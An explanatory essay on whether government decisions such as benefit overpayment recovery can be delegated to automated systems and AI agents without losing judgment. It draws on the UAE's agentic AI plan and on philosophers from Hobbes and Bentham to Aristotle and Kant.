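# Which Political Decisions Can Be Delegated to Automated Systems Without Losing Judgment

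## What reckoning, judgment and delegation mean

Public bodies now use automated systems to prepare, and sometimes to make, many decisions they once left to officials, such as how much tax a person owes, which firms an inspector visits and who gets a permit. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how far governments can automate such decisions. They disagree partly about machines and partly about political decisions. In the broad sense, political decisions include the choices of ministers and parliaments and the far more numerous choices that officials make in their name.

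Suppose a benefits office learns that a claimant worked while receiving benefit, and must decide whether to reclaim money from her. The benefit is 800 a month, and the office withdraws half of whatever she earns above 200. Her employer reported a payment of 900 in March. Half of the 700 above the limit is 350, so the correct benefit for March was 450 and the office overpaid her by 350. Anyone with the rule and the figures will get the same number, and a computer will get it fastest.

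But the 900 may have been wages for three months of casual work, paid in one sum. Spread over January, February and March, it comes to 300 a month, so the benefit falls by only 50 each month and the overpayment is 150. Arithmetic yields both answers and gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose also that the law lets the office reclaim only what the claimant could reasonably have known she was not entitled to, and that she had phoned about the job and a clerk had told her not to worry. Someone then has to judge whether she could reasonably have known. If she could, the office may still be free to waive the debt or spread the repayments because she has two children and no savings. Somebody also had to decide that the state should pursue small debts from poor people at all.

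### Reckoning and judgment

The usual names for the two kinds of thinking in this example come from Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, whose book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2019. The abstract of a talk he gave on the same theme describes reckoning as the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and includes in it both older AI that worked by logic and newer AI that learns from data. A system that reckons, or calculates, manipulates symbols or numbers to reach a result, without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. The subtraction that produced 350 is correct even if the payroll record belongs to another woman with the same name.

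Judgment, for Smith, is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it has to suit the situation and be accountable to it. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) written after Smith's death, quotes his view that judgment is the standard to which human thinking should aspire. Plenty of human decisions therefore fall short of it, and an official who gets through forty files in a morning may only be reckoning. Reckoning can also be difficult. Mitchell counts winning gold medals in mathematics competitions and predicting protein structures as reckoning. Smith also held that no existing approach to AI comes near judgment, but that claim needs a separate argument.

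For government, judgment can be defined more plainly as deciding a particular case well where no rule settles it completely, and answering for the decision. The official who concludes that the claimant could not have known about the overpayment has to weigh the telephone call, the wording of the letters she received and perhaps her command of the language, and then defend the conclusion to a superior or a court.

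How much judgment a decision needs depends partly on how the legislature wrote the law. Lawyers distinguish a rule, which fixes the outcome in advance (a speed limit), from a standard, which leaves the outcome to be decided in each case (drive reasonably). A parliament could replace "could reasonably have known" with "the office shall reclaim every overpayment above 100". A computer could then handle the whole decision, but the woman whom the clerk misinformed would have to repay the overpayment. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many claimants are in her position and how inconsistently officials had interpreted "reasonably".

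Discretion, a narrower legal idea, is an official's freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes. The official has discretion if, for example, the law allows them to waive the debt, spread it over two years or demand it at once. Discretion and judgment can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them. Deciding whether the claimant could reasonably have known requires judgment but leaves the official no discretion, because if the answer is no, the law forbids the office to reclaim anything. An official who gives every debtor the same twelve instalments without looking at the file uses discretion but not judgment.

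Political judgment is judgment on matters shared by people who hold different standpoints and disagree about ends. Whether the state should pursue small debts from poor people is such a matter. One citizen thinks the state must account for all public money, while another thinks a family's rent comes first. More data about debts would not bring them to agree, because they want different things. Parliament or a minister has usually decided the question already, and the official handling a case works within that decision.

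### Degrees of delegation and kinds of system

Delegation means letting a system prepare, recommend or make a decision that a person or public body would otherwise make. In the most limited form, the system collects the claimant's pay records and calculates the 350, and the official does everything else. A system that recommends also proposes an outcome, such as full recovery at 30 a month, which the official accepts or changes. A system that decides subject to review issues the demand itself, and an official can reverse it. In the fullest form, the system decides alone, and no official has to review the decision.

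In practice, the degrees of delegation are hard to tell apart. An official who accepts every recommendation adds little beyond a signature. Similarly, if an office looks at a demand only when the claimant complains, any demand the claimant doesn't contest takes effect without anyone examining the individual case. Such a decision is fully automated, even though the office can truthfully say that its staff review decisions.

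Governments use three kinds of system for this work. In the oldest kind, programmers translate a statute into coded rules, and the same facts always produce the same result. A competent reader of the code can trace how the program arrived at the 350. The program cannot apply a word like "reasonably" unless someone has first replaced it with a condition that a computer can check.

Statistical prediction finds which features accompanied an outcome, such as undeclared earnings, in past cases and uses them to score each new claimant. Before the system runs, people choose its objective, the quantity it is to predict or maximise, and a threshold, the score above which a prediction triggers an official act. A claimant who scores 0.83 gets a letter if the threshold is 0.80, but not if it is 0.85. Her score describes how often people who resemble her in the data turned out to have undeclared earnings,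 and does not establish that she has any.

The newest kind of system is the agent built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Developers connect the model to databases, email and other software. According to Gokulan's (2026) Gulf News report, *UAE's next AI leap*, a chatbot responds to questions, while an agent carries out tasks and coordinates several actions by itself. At the end of 2026, such an agent can read a claimant's file, query the payroll records, work out the sum, then write and send the letter, without a person directing each step. In software work, the strongest agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Agents can also apply a word like "reasonably" to a set of facts and give reasons in fluent prose, which older systems could not do.

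The kind of system does not determine how much is delegated. A system of coded rules can make a decision without a person, while an agent might only prepare a file for a person to decide on.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's official text, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and quotes him as saying that AI models can now "run an independent series of actions without human intervention". The government will assess ministers and directors general on how well and how quickly they adopt the plan. Taken literally, this is the fullest degree of delegation, but in the same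 speech the prime minister called AI a partner that would "support decisions", which implies much less delegation.

Most of the work since then has been preparation. On 18 May the Cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase, told each ministry to form a team under its minister, and launched training for 80,000 federal employees, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026) from the state news agency, WAM. The first agents followed two days later, for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. They mostly help staff, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). The tax agent is meant to improve data checks, and the customer-service agent finds information for the employee who deals with the customer.

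In late September the finance ministry was still trying out agents in workshops with the people who use its services. According to WAM's *Ministry of Finance convenes Customer Council* (2026), the trials covered six areas, including budget preparation, payroll and procurement, and participants discussed which tasks an agent could support and what checks it would need before adoption. In mid-October, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026), a ministerial council heard about a phased rollout of agents that was still to come in "the next phase".

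On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy, together with FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run their agents. The target has since become vaguer. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes it as a transition to "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, which a system that only prepares files would satisfy. In the English-language press, WAM reports that the prime minister approved a strategy for "Agentic AI", while The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports that he adopted one for "assistive AI". Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the company Reem Finance, had already drawn a similar distinction in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*.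 He called the 50% achievable if it means services that AI assists, but thought that questions of trust and accountability would still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

The plan also extends beyond public services. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the deputy prime minister who oversees it, wants agents to help "shape policies and decisions", according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). The emirate of Abu Dhabi, which has its own government below the federal one, has moved some way towards this. In September its Executive Council met with the help of an agentic platform, and AI tools shaped the discussion of major public programmes, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

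The UAE's federal government does exclude some decisions. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said in October that officials had reviewed all government services and asked how serious a mistake would be. In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services*, he said some use of AI was tolerable in about 70% of services, while the risk in the other 30% was more than the government would accept. He also drew a "red line" at decisions that affect a person's livelihood. That criterion would allow an agent to renew a document but not to reclaim a benefit.

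Work permits are harder to place. Foreign workers' livelihoods depend on them, and The National lists them among the first tasks for Mira, a personal assistant that the government plans to offer the public from March 2027. Mira stays on the permitted side of Al Olama's line if it only takes in applications and passes them on, but not if it also refuses them. It is unclear from the announcements which the government intends.

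### Three meanings of "losing judgment"

Critics of plans to automate political decisions often warn that judgment will be lost. This warning can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

Losing judgment can mean that decisions get worse. The office reclaims 350 from a woman who owed 150, or reclaims money from a woman who could not have known she was overpaid. This was one of the two things that terrified Smith, whom Mitchell quotes: "that we will rely on reckoning systems in situations that require genuine judgment". Researchers can test for it by giving the same cases to a system and to officials and counting the errors, if they can agree on what an error is. Agreeing is simple for the sum owed and much harder for what someone could "reasonably" have known.

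Losing judgment can also mean that people lose the ability to judge. Officials who have spent ten years approving proposed outcomes may no longer be able to work one out for themselves, or to notice when a proposal is odd. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum argue in *Does algorithmic reckoning harm our ability for moral judgement?* that human judgment is closely tied to learning, so a society that lets algorithms replace it may change its morality in ways it cannot undo. Smith also feared that people would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect it of each other. An ability can weaken even while results improve, as when people with pocket calculators get more of their sums right but do fewer of them in their heads.

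The last meaning is that the decision stops being anyone's own. The claimant asks why she has to pay, and the clerk can tell her only that the system issued the demand. Al Olama says in Gulf News that the institution that deployed the agent is responsible for harm. She would then know whom to hold liable, but she still wouldn't have a person who has looked at her case and will defend the outcome as their own decision. She might want one even if the amount demanded were exactly right.

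The main positions on delegation differ over which of these losses matters. People who think calculation can replace judgment count only worse decisions as a loss, and they expect fewer of them. Those who think judgment moves to the designers reply that someone still owns the decision, namely whoever wrote the rule or set the threshold. Those who would keep some decisions with people, however good the machine becomes, are mostly concerned with what the claimant and the clerk lose.

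## The view that calculation can replace judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith treats reckoning and judgment as different kinds of thinking, but several earlier philosophers thought there was only one kind. On their view, an official who decides whether a claimant "could reasonably have known" about an overpayment is calculating, even though she may never have listed the factors she considers and might struggle to say how much weight she gives each one. They would therefore hold that no judgment would be lost if a machine did the same calculation openly and with fewer mistakes.

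### Reasoning as addition

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes stated this view briefly in chapter 5 of *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting, and he applied this to more than numbers. Logicians add two names to make a statement, and two statements to make a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from them. Writers on politics add up agreements to find people's duties. Lawyers add laws and facts to find whether someone acted rightly. The benefits office does the lawyers' kind of addition when it combines the rule on earnings with the payroll record and gets a debt of 350. For Hobbes, working out what the claimant could have known would be a longer addition of the same sort.

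A total is only as reliable as the items in it. Hobbes compares people who take their conclusions from books to a householder who adds up his bills without checking how each was calculated or what he is paying for. He says such people know nothing and only believe. In reasoning, the items are the meanings of words, and he thought only geometers began by defining their words.

In the same chapter, Hobbes adds a qualification that matters more for government than his definition of reason. Even expert arithmeticians make mistakes, and an account is not correct just because many people have approved it. When two parties dispute an account, they must therefore agree on an arbitrator and accept the ruling, or else fight or leave the matter undecided. Hobbes extends this to debates of every kind. People who demand that right reason should decide usually mean their own reason, and he likens them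 to a card player who treats whichever suit he holds most of as trumps. So even if a correct answer exists, the authority to impose it comes from the parties' agreement to let someone decide, not from its correctness. A clerk who tells the claimant that the computer worked out the 350 has explained how the figure was calculated, but the claimant may have been asking who made it binding on her.

In *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), Hobbes explains why people quarrel over law and politics but not over mathematics. In mathematics, truth does not conflict with people's interests. Law and politics concern people's rights and profit, and whenever reason is against a man, "so oft will a man be against reason". This explanation answers one objection to the view that calculation can replace judgment, which is that political disputes never end the way mathematical ones do. If the disputants'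 interests cause the trouble, a calculator with nothing to gain would be an improvement. But Hobbes did not think the science was ready. In *Leviathan* he advises anyone who lacks an infallible science to rely on natural judgment, and calls it folly to follow general maxims that have many exceptions.

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who admired Hobbes as a young man, set out to build such a science. In the late 1670s he planned to give every basic concept a number and every compound concept the product of its parts' numbers. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", defined as rational animal, is 6. To test whether all humans are animals, one divides 6 by 2. The result is a whole number, so the statement is true. Dividing 2 by 6 gives a fraction, so it is false that all animals are human. Once every concept had a number, he thought, two people who disagreed could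 say "let us calculate" and find out who was right.

Leibniz wanted calculation to settle practical quarrels as well as scientific questions. He compared people who argue to two merchants who owe each other money from many transactions but never draw up the accounts, while each exaggerates what the other owes. He thought that few people can list all the considerations on both sides of a decision, and fewer can weigh them, so the better speaker wins. He wanted a balance that would weigh arguments precisely, and in a passage quoted in Dascal's *The Balance of Reason*, he valued it above the art of making gold. He didn't think uncertainty ruled this out. Cussens's *Leibniz's Logic* quotes his claim that we can always determine what is most probable on given premises, along with his admission that nobody had yet established this part of logic. Leibniz thought a few chosen people could finish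 the whole project in five years, and morals and metaphysics in two. He never found the true numbers that his rules required and had to test them on invented ones.

Leibniz once tried to prove the answer to a live political question. When the Polish throne fell vacant in 1668, he was twenty-two, and he wrote a demonstration under a Lithuanian pseudonym that the nobles should elect Philip Wilhelm of Neuburg. *Leibniz's Model of Political Thinking* (Voisé, 1967) describes a work of some 350 pages and 60 propositions, each meant to follow from the ones before. In one chain, Leibniz argues that the nobles control the votes in the diet and the diet represents the republic, so the republic is in the nobles' power. He infers that the republic and the nobility are one legal person, so whatever is good for the nobles is good for Poland. A Polish peasant could have accepted every other step and rejected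 that conclusion. Voisé points out that the inference needs a further premise, which Leibniz left out and which is doubtful at best.

Leibniz's patron had picked the candidate before Leibniz wrote the proof. The nobles had already elected someone else when the printer finished the book.

### Condorcet on who should decide

A century later the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, calculated how far one can trust the people who decide. In his 1785 essay on majority decisions he supposed that a question has a right answer, that each voter finds it with the same probability *p*, and that the voters make their mistakes independently. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is then

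P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n.

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The formula adds the chances of every split in which more than half are right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, in a group of 11 about 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

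Condorcet could now treat the design of a court as a problem in arithmetic. Given how reliable the judges are, one can calculate how many a court needs, and how large a majority, to keep the risk of convicting an innocent person below a given level, but someone still has to choose that level.

Both of his other assumptions matter for automated decisions. A hundred copies of one AI model that read the same file tend to make the same mistakes, so their majority is hardly more reliable than a single copy. He also assumes that the question put to the voters has a right answer. The question of how much a claimant earned in March has one, but the question of whether the state should pursue small debts from poor people may not.

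### Bentham's sum

Jeremy Bentham, an English legal reformer, thought that questions of the second sort have right answers too. He judged laws by the greatest happiness of the greatest number. He probably found this formula in the work of the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham (1789) wrote that pleasure and the avoidance of pain are the legislator's ends, so the legislator has to know how to measure them. For one person, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on how intense, long, certain and near it is. For an act, he added fecundity (the chance that more of the same will follow) and purity (the chance that the opposite will not follow). For a group, he also added extent, the number of people affected. One totals the pleasures and pains for each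 person, then adds the totals together.

Suppose the claimant does owe the money, and the office can demand it at once or in twelve monthly instalments. An immediate demand would cause her hardship of intensity 5 for three months, with a probability of 0.8, which makes 12 units of pain. Each of her two children would suffer at intensity 2 for the same time and with the same probability, which adds 9.6 units and brings the total to 21.6. Instalments would cause her hardship of intensity 1 for twelve months, also with a probability of 0.8, and would leave the children unharmed. That makes 9.6 units, and the burden of delay and paperwork on taxpayers adds 3, for a total of 12.6. The office should therefore offer instalments.

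A utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, need not accept any division between tasks for judgment and tasks for reckoning. On this view, a decision is difficult because facts are missing, which more data can help with, or because there are too many facts to add up, which faster arithmetic can help with. An experienced official's sense of a case is also an estimate of a quantity, and a better estimate from any source should replace it. Smith would object that the machine has no commitment to the world it calculates about. The utilitarian can answer that the same instalments leave the children equally well fed, whether or not the system that set them cared about the children.

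A utilitarian can also count the other losses that critics of automation fear, such as officials forgetting how to judge, or claimants feeling humiliated because no person looked at their case, as pains to be added to the sum. A utilitarian might then keep human officials in some offices, but only as long as doing so gave a better total.

Bentham asked legislators and judges to keep his procedure in view and follow it as closely as they could, but he did not expect anyone to complete it before every decision. Part of the difficulty was the labour involved, which is much less of an obstacle now. A modern successor to his approach in AI ethics aims to fulfil as many human preferences as possible. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, traces its influence to the optimising habits of computer scientists and economists, and considers it open to serious objections.

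### Rules without regard for persons

Someone who finds Bentham's units absurd may still want officials to calculate, as a protection against favouritism. The German sociologist Max Weber described this attraction in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. A modern bureaucracy applies "calculable rules" "without regard for persons", so a clerk who went to school with an applicant's father treats the applicant like anyone else. Weber thought a bureaucracy does its distinctive work better the more completely it shuts out love, hatred and every other feeling that cannot be calculated. He discussed the image of the judge as a vending machine that takes in the files and the fee and gives out the verdict and the reasons. Lawyers hated the image, but Weber thought bureaucracy pushed the law some way towards it.

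Weber also observed that people without property gain little from formal equality and often want justice that fits their circumstances, which calculable rules exclude. He did not extend these rules to political leaders. In his view, an official should carry out an instruction conscientiously even when he thinks it wrong, while a leader has to take a side and answer for it personally. His argument supports automating much of a clerk's work but none of a minister's.

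In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers mainly when outsiders distrust them. From 1936 American law required the benefits of federal flood-control projects to exceed their costs. The Army Corps of Engineers, which built the dams, faced opposition from railways, power companies and a rival agency, so it made the comparison a strict routine, which made it hard to accuse the Corps of favouring anyone. French state engineers, whose standing was more secure, also calculated but left themselves more discretion. "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide," Porter wrote. A firm that loses a contract on a published score can at least check the score, and has less reason to suspect that the winner was chosen for its connections.

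This explains why a distrusted government gains from calculating. It is weaker evidence that calculation improves decisions, because an agency under suspicion has reason to prefer what it can count and defend over what matters more. In *Governance of Algorithms*, Innerarity places automated decisions in the same tradition and expects them to share the faults of bureaucracies, which promised objectivity but often produced new distortions.

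### Variation as injustice

Even if no official has favourites, the claimant's debt may still depend on which official handles her file. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein argue that this is an injustice in its own right. They define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be identical, whereas bias is error that leans in one direction. In their view, random errors do not cancel out, because an office that charges one claimant too much and another too little has treated both wrongly, even if the average is right.

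They measure overall error as the average squared mistake, which equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Suppose the correct demand is 150 and two clerks handle equal numbers of such cases. One always asks for 100 and the other for 200, so their bias is zero, their noise is 50 and their overall error is 2,500. A program that demands 170 from everybody has a bias of 20 and no noise, so its error is 400, which makes it far better by this measure.

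The program overcharges every claimant, while the clerks overcharge half of them. Squaring the errors ignores this difference because it treats a demand that is 50 too high as no worse than one that is 50 too low. A woman with no savings might dispute that. Any comparison between people and machines therefore requires first deciding how bad each kind of error is.

Coded rules and fixed statistical models treat identical files identically, but an agent built on a language model may not, because its answer can change between runs or with the wording of the file. *Noise* doesn't propose handing most judgments to machines. It mainly recommends "decision hygiene", such as having several people assess a case independently before they discuss it, and it accepts that some ways of reducing noise aren't worthwhile. Some variation also isn't noise. If one claimant had phoned the office about her job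 and another had not, justice may require different outcomes. The argument gives a reason to measure whether human decisions vary enough to justify automation.

### Two modern defences

Fiona McEvoy, who writes on the ethics of technology, argues that governments could one day have a duty to consult machines. Her premise is that people with political power must make the best decisions they can with reasonable effort, and that this duty covers their methods as well as their intentions. She draws on the philosopher Jason Brennan's principle that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through incompetent decisions. She then lists ways human judgment fails: first impressions outweigh later evidence, dislike of a technology makes its risks look larger, and small samples mislead even careful institutions. She gives the example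 of the Gates Foundation, which spent $1.7 billion creating small schools after a study found many small schools among the best. Small schools were also common among the worst, because results vary more with fewer pupils.

Third, she argues that statistical methods often predict better than experts, including experts on politics. She concludes that if engineers build a system that is both ethically sound and demonstrably better, politicians must consult it and take its advice seriously. But she doesn't want the system to replace governments, and she thinks politicians have no duty to consult one until an ethical system exists. She also grants that experienced people judge well in settings regular enough to learn from, such as nursing or firefighting, though she doubts that politics is one of them.

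McEvoy distinguishes two purposes of accountability: punishing mistakes and preventing the next one. Machines cannot serve the first, a loss she accepts because she thinks retribution does little for society. She thinks they serve the second better than people do, since engineers can correct every copy of a system after a single error. Neither purpose covers the claimant who wants a person to defend the decision in her own case.

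She has more trouble with disagreement about which outcome is best. She suggests simulating what would have happened under other decisions, but admits that people would still have to agree on which simulated world was better. She concludes that where people can't easily tell whether the system chose the best option, they can't easily tell that it did meaningful damage either. This does not follow. Two parties may never agree on whether closing a hospital was the best use of the money, but the patients who now travel two hours for care can easily tell that the closure harmed them.

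Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, goes further and considers letting AI make and carry out policy. His argument has three premises. The first is that a society should evaluate policies by its fundamental moral values, and that the first purpose of politics is to identify them. The second is that society should then adopt the policies that best serve those values. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas, including science, engineering and complex economic questions. If all three are true, he argues, AI should have the power to make policy in those areas.

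The third premise was hypothetical when Sætra wrote, and he called his argument void until it came true. He imagines a magical decision box to set the technical questions aside. A society finds the box, gives it goals and constraints, and establishes through rigorous tests that it makes better policy than human experts, though nobody can work out how. Sætra thinks the society should use the box, provided that his argument survives five objections, which he addresses.

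The first objection is that people need full political participation to live well. He replies that few have it now, and that debates about basic values might be easier to join than debates about technical policy. The second objection is that a government in which people take no part lacks legitimacy. He answers that people would still set its direction and could help design the systems. He cites a food-donation service in which people affected by the algorithm helped design it, with gains in efficiency and perceived fairness.

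The third objection is that computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra replies that, taken literally, this would rule out automatic braking in cars. The fourth is that nobody can follow the machine's reasoning. He replies that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and that they can judge a policy by its results. The fifth is that nobody would be accountable. He proposes holding the manufacturers responsible or setting up a human council to supervise the machines.

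Some of these replies are better than others. The braking example shows that the third objection is too broad as stated, but it leaves open a narrower version that covers only the exercise of public power over a person. On transparency, Sætra argues that a decision is transparent if nobody hides any part of the process, even if no one can understand it. But a claimant who wants to contest a decision needs reasons she can understand, and access to millions of numerical settings would not give her any. Judging policies by their results works well for traffic lights, where accidents and delays show up within weeks, but badly for pensions or climate policy, where the results arrive after the people who chose the policy have left office.

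Sætra concedes that people must keep control of society's goals, and that they need a way to monitor the machines, step in when they fail and reduce their role. He grants that seemingly technical questions are also political, and that giving power to an AI system gives power to the companies that build it. He calls his defence shallow partly because it leaves out bias, discrimination and liberty. Supporters of democracy can accept the conclusion of a University of Oslo summary of his work that if human involvement in politics really matters to us, we may need new and stronger arguments for it.

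### Before the sum can begin

Sætra leaves the choice of values to people, and McEvoy needs them to agree on which world is better. Bentham's method also requires people to decide at the start whose interests count and how much weight each gets. In the example of the claimant, these decisions can reverse the answer even when the arithmetic is correct. If the office leaves out the children, the immediate demand totals 12 units against 12.6 for instalments, so the immediate demand becomes the better choice. The same happens if the office counts the children but gives each unit of the taxpayers' inconvenience more than four times the weight of a unit of the claimant's hardship.

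Observing people's choices cannot reveal the right weights. The claimant's choices show what she prefers, and choices between gambles can show how strongly she prefers one thing relative to another. But a scale with every number doubled would describe her choices equally well, and it would double her contribution to the total. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation can establish how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Bentham himself, in a manuscript, likened adding up different people's happiness to adding twenty apples to twenty pears, and admitted that the total might strictly speaking be a fiction. He kept it because he thought political reasoning could not proceed without it.

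In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society both choose consistently under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society's scale must be a weighted sum of the individuals' scales. His proof does not determine the weights, so somebody still has to supply them.

Defenders of calculation can fairly reply that an official who grants instalments because of the two children has also compared their hardship with the taxpayers' inconvenience. If such comparisons are meaningless, her decision is as unfounded as the machine's. If rough comparisons are possible, she can write hers down, other people can criticise them, and a machine can apply them consistently. The objection therefore gives no reason to think that people weigh better than machines do, but it does show that a machine's total depends on weights that arithmetic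 alone cannot supply.

Disagreement about ends is harder to resolve by calculation. Innerarity gives the example of a system that assigns pupils to schools in New York. It can satisfy as many families' first choices as possible, or it can aim for a social mix in each school, and there are good reasons for both. An algorithm can find the best allocation for either aim, or for any fixed compromise between them, but he considers the choice among these a political question. He adds that the decision about what is computable cannot itself be computed. If he means that a machine could not propose a compromise, he goes too far. A language model can readily produce one and give reasons for it, though the families would have no obligation to accept it.

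Condorcet discovered in the same 1785 essay that voting does not always settle the matter either. Suppose three committee members must decide whether the office should recover every debt, only large debts or none. The first ranks the options in that order. The second prefers large debts only, then none, then every debt. The third prefers none, then every debt, then large debts only. By two votes to one, the committee prefers recovering every debt to recovering only large ones, only large ones to none, and none to every debt. Each option loses to another, even though everyone has voted sincerely and the count is right. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no method that uses only people's rankings can always avoid such cycles while meeting a few modest conditions of fairness.

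Legislatures reach decisions by fixing an agenda, bargaining and holding a final vote, and the losers usually accept the outcome because they accept the procedure. Hobbes proposed an arbitrator for parties who dispute a finished calculation, but here the parties need one before the calculation can start, to decide whose pains count and how much. Where a law already specifies this in enough detail, as it does for the rate at which earnings reduce a benefit, the case for calculation is strong. Otherwise, whoever configures the machine will have to choose, unless people first settle the matter by arguing about it, which is what Hannah Arendt thought politics consists of.

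## The view that political judgment cannot be calculated

Many philosophers, including Aristotle and the political theorist Hannah Arendt, have denied that calculation can replace judgment, but their reasons differ and apply to different kinds of machine. Aristotle's argument is about written rules, so it applies mainly to statutes written as computer code. Arendt's is about who does the judging, so it would apply regardless of how the machine worked.

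### Cases that the legislator did not foresee

In book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that a decision can depart from the law and still be just, because "all law is universal" but some matters allow no correct universal statement. A legislator writes for the usual case, knowing there will be exceptions, and in those a judge should decide as the legislator would have if present. Aristotle calls this correction of legal justice equity, and compares it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of the stone. His example in the *Rhetoric* is a law against wounding with iron, which a man breaks if he hits someone while wearing an iron ring, even though the law was not written with rings in mind. *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice* traces the argument to his wider view that ethics allows only a broad outline of the truth.

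The benefits office's rule on monthly earnings was likewise written with people paid every month in mind, not the woman who received three months' wages at once. A program that follows the text charges her 350, while an official who asks what parliament would have said about late wages charges her 150.

A programmer can add an exception for payments that cover several months. But the exception is general too, and sooner or later it will give the wrong result, for example when someone receives a yearly bonus mostly for work she did before she claimed any benefit. Aristotle's argument therefore shows that no list of rules written in advance will give the right answer every time. It does not show that odd cases are common enough to justify letting officials depart from the text, and at the start of the *Rhetoric* Aristotle himself recommends that laws settle as much as possible and leave as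 little as possible to judges. He reasons that a few wise legislators are easier to find than many wise judges, and that judges decide in a hurry, under the influence of friendship, hatred and self-interest.

A machine could also attempt his test for the exceptional case. The test requires working out what the legislator would probably have said, and a system that has processed the parliamentary debates could try to predict that.

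### Kant on applying a rule

Immanuel Kant found a difficulty in ordinary cases as well. Suppose earnings reduce a benefit, and a claimant has received 40 from a neighbour whose dog she looked after. The clerk has to decide whether the 40 counts as earnings. Under a second rule, payments for work might count as earnings, but the clerk would then have to decide whether minding a dog for a friend is work. A third rule, defining work, would also have to be applied. If every application required a further rule, nobody could apply one. People do apply rules, so at some point they must recognise that a case falls under a rule without having a rule for recognising it.

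In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant describes judgment, the ability to apply rules to particular cases, as a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. A doctor, a judge or a ruler may know many excellent rules and still apply them badly, because they lack either the talent or practice on real cases.

Kant later decided that his examination of reason would be incomplete unless he treated judgment separately, so he wrote the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that the book is about beauty and about purpose in nature. In it, Kant distinguishes two kinds of judgment. In determining judgment, one already has the rule or concept and asks whether the case falls under it, as the clerk does with the 40. In reflecting judgment, one has only the case and must find a concept for it.

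Suppose a claimant broadcasts her daily life caring for a disabled son, and strangers send her small sums. The law mentions wages, gifts and business income, and the payments partly resemble each. An official who thinks none of these categories fits has to decide which features of the payments matter, such as how regular they are and whether the senders expect anything in return. In doing so, she may create a new category that her colleagues will use for years.

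### What the regress proves about systems that learn

An ordinary program doesn't fall into Kant's regress, because a processor's circuits change state without needing a rule about how to carry out an instruction. The regress has to stop somewhere, and Kant's argument does not show that only a mind can stop it. The program's weakness is that someone must record the 40 as earnings before the program can subtract anything, and that step requires judgment.

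Systems that learn from cases can take that step too. Engineers train such a system on thousands of past files, adjusting its numerical settings until its outputs match what officials decided. Nobody writes a rule for "could reasonably have known", and nobody can read one off the settings afterwards. Every step inside the system is still arithmetic, but the rules of arithmetic don't specify what claimants could have known, just as the laws of chemistry govern a clerk's brain without specifying what is reasonable. Kant himself thought the great benefit of examples was that they sharpen judgment. A system trained on cases is closer to his account of how people improve their judgment than to a rulebook, so the regress argument cannot rule it out.

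Past cases do not settle the next one any more than rules do. Suppose a system is trained on 10,000 files, and in each the claimant had relied either on a clerk's advice, which excused her, or on the office's website, which did not. A new claimant asked the office's chatbot, which told her not to worry. The chatbot resembles the clerk because it answered her own question, and it resembles the website because it is software that the office offers to everybody. Excusing her and not excusing her are both consistent with all 10,000 files. Details of the system's training will determine which result it produces.

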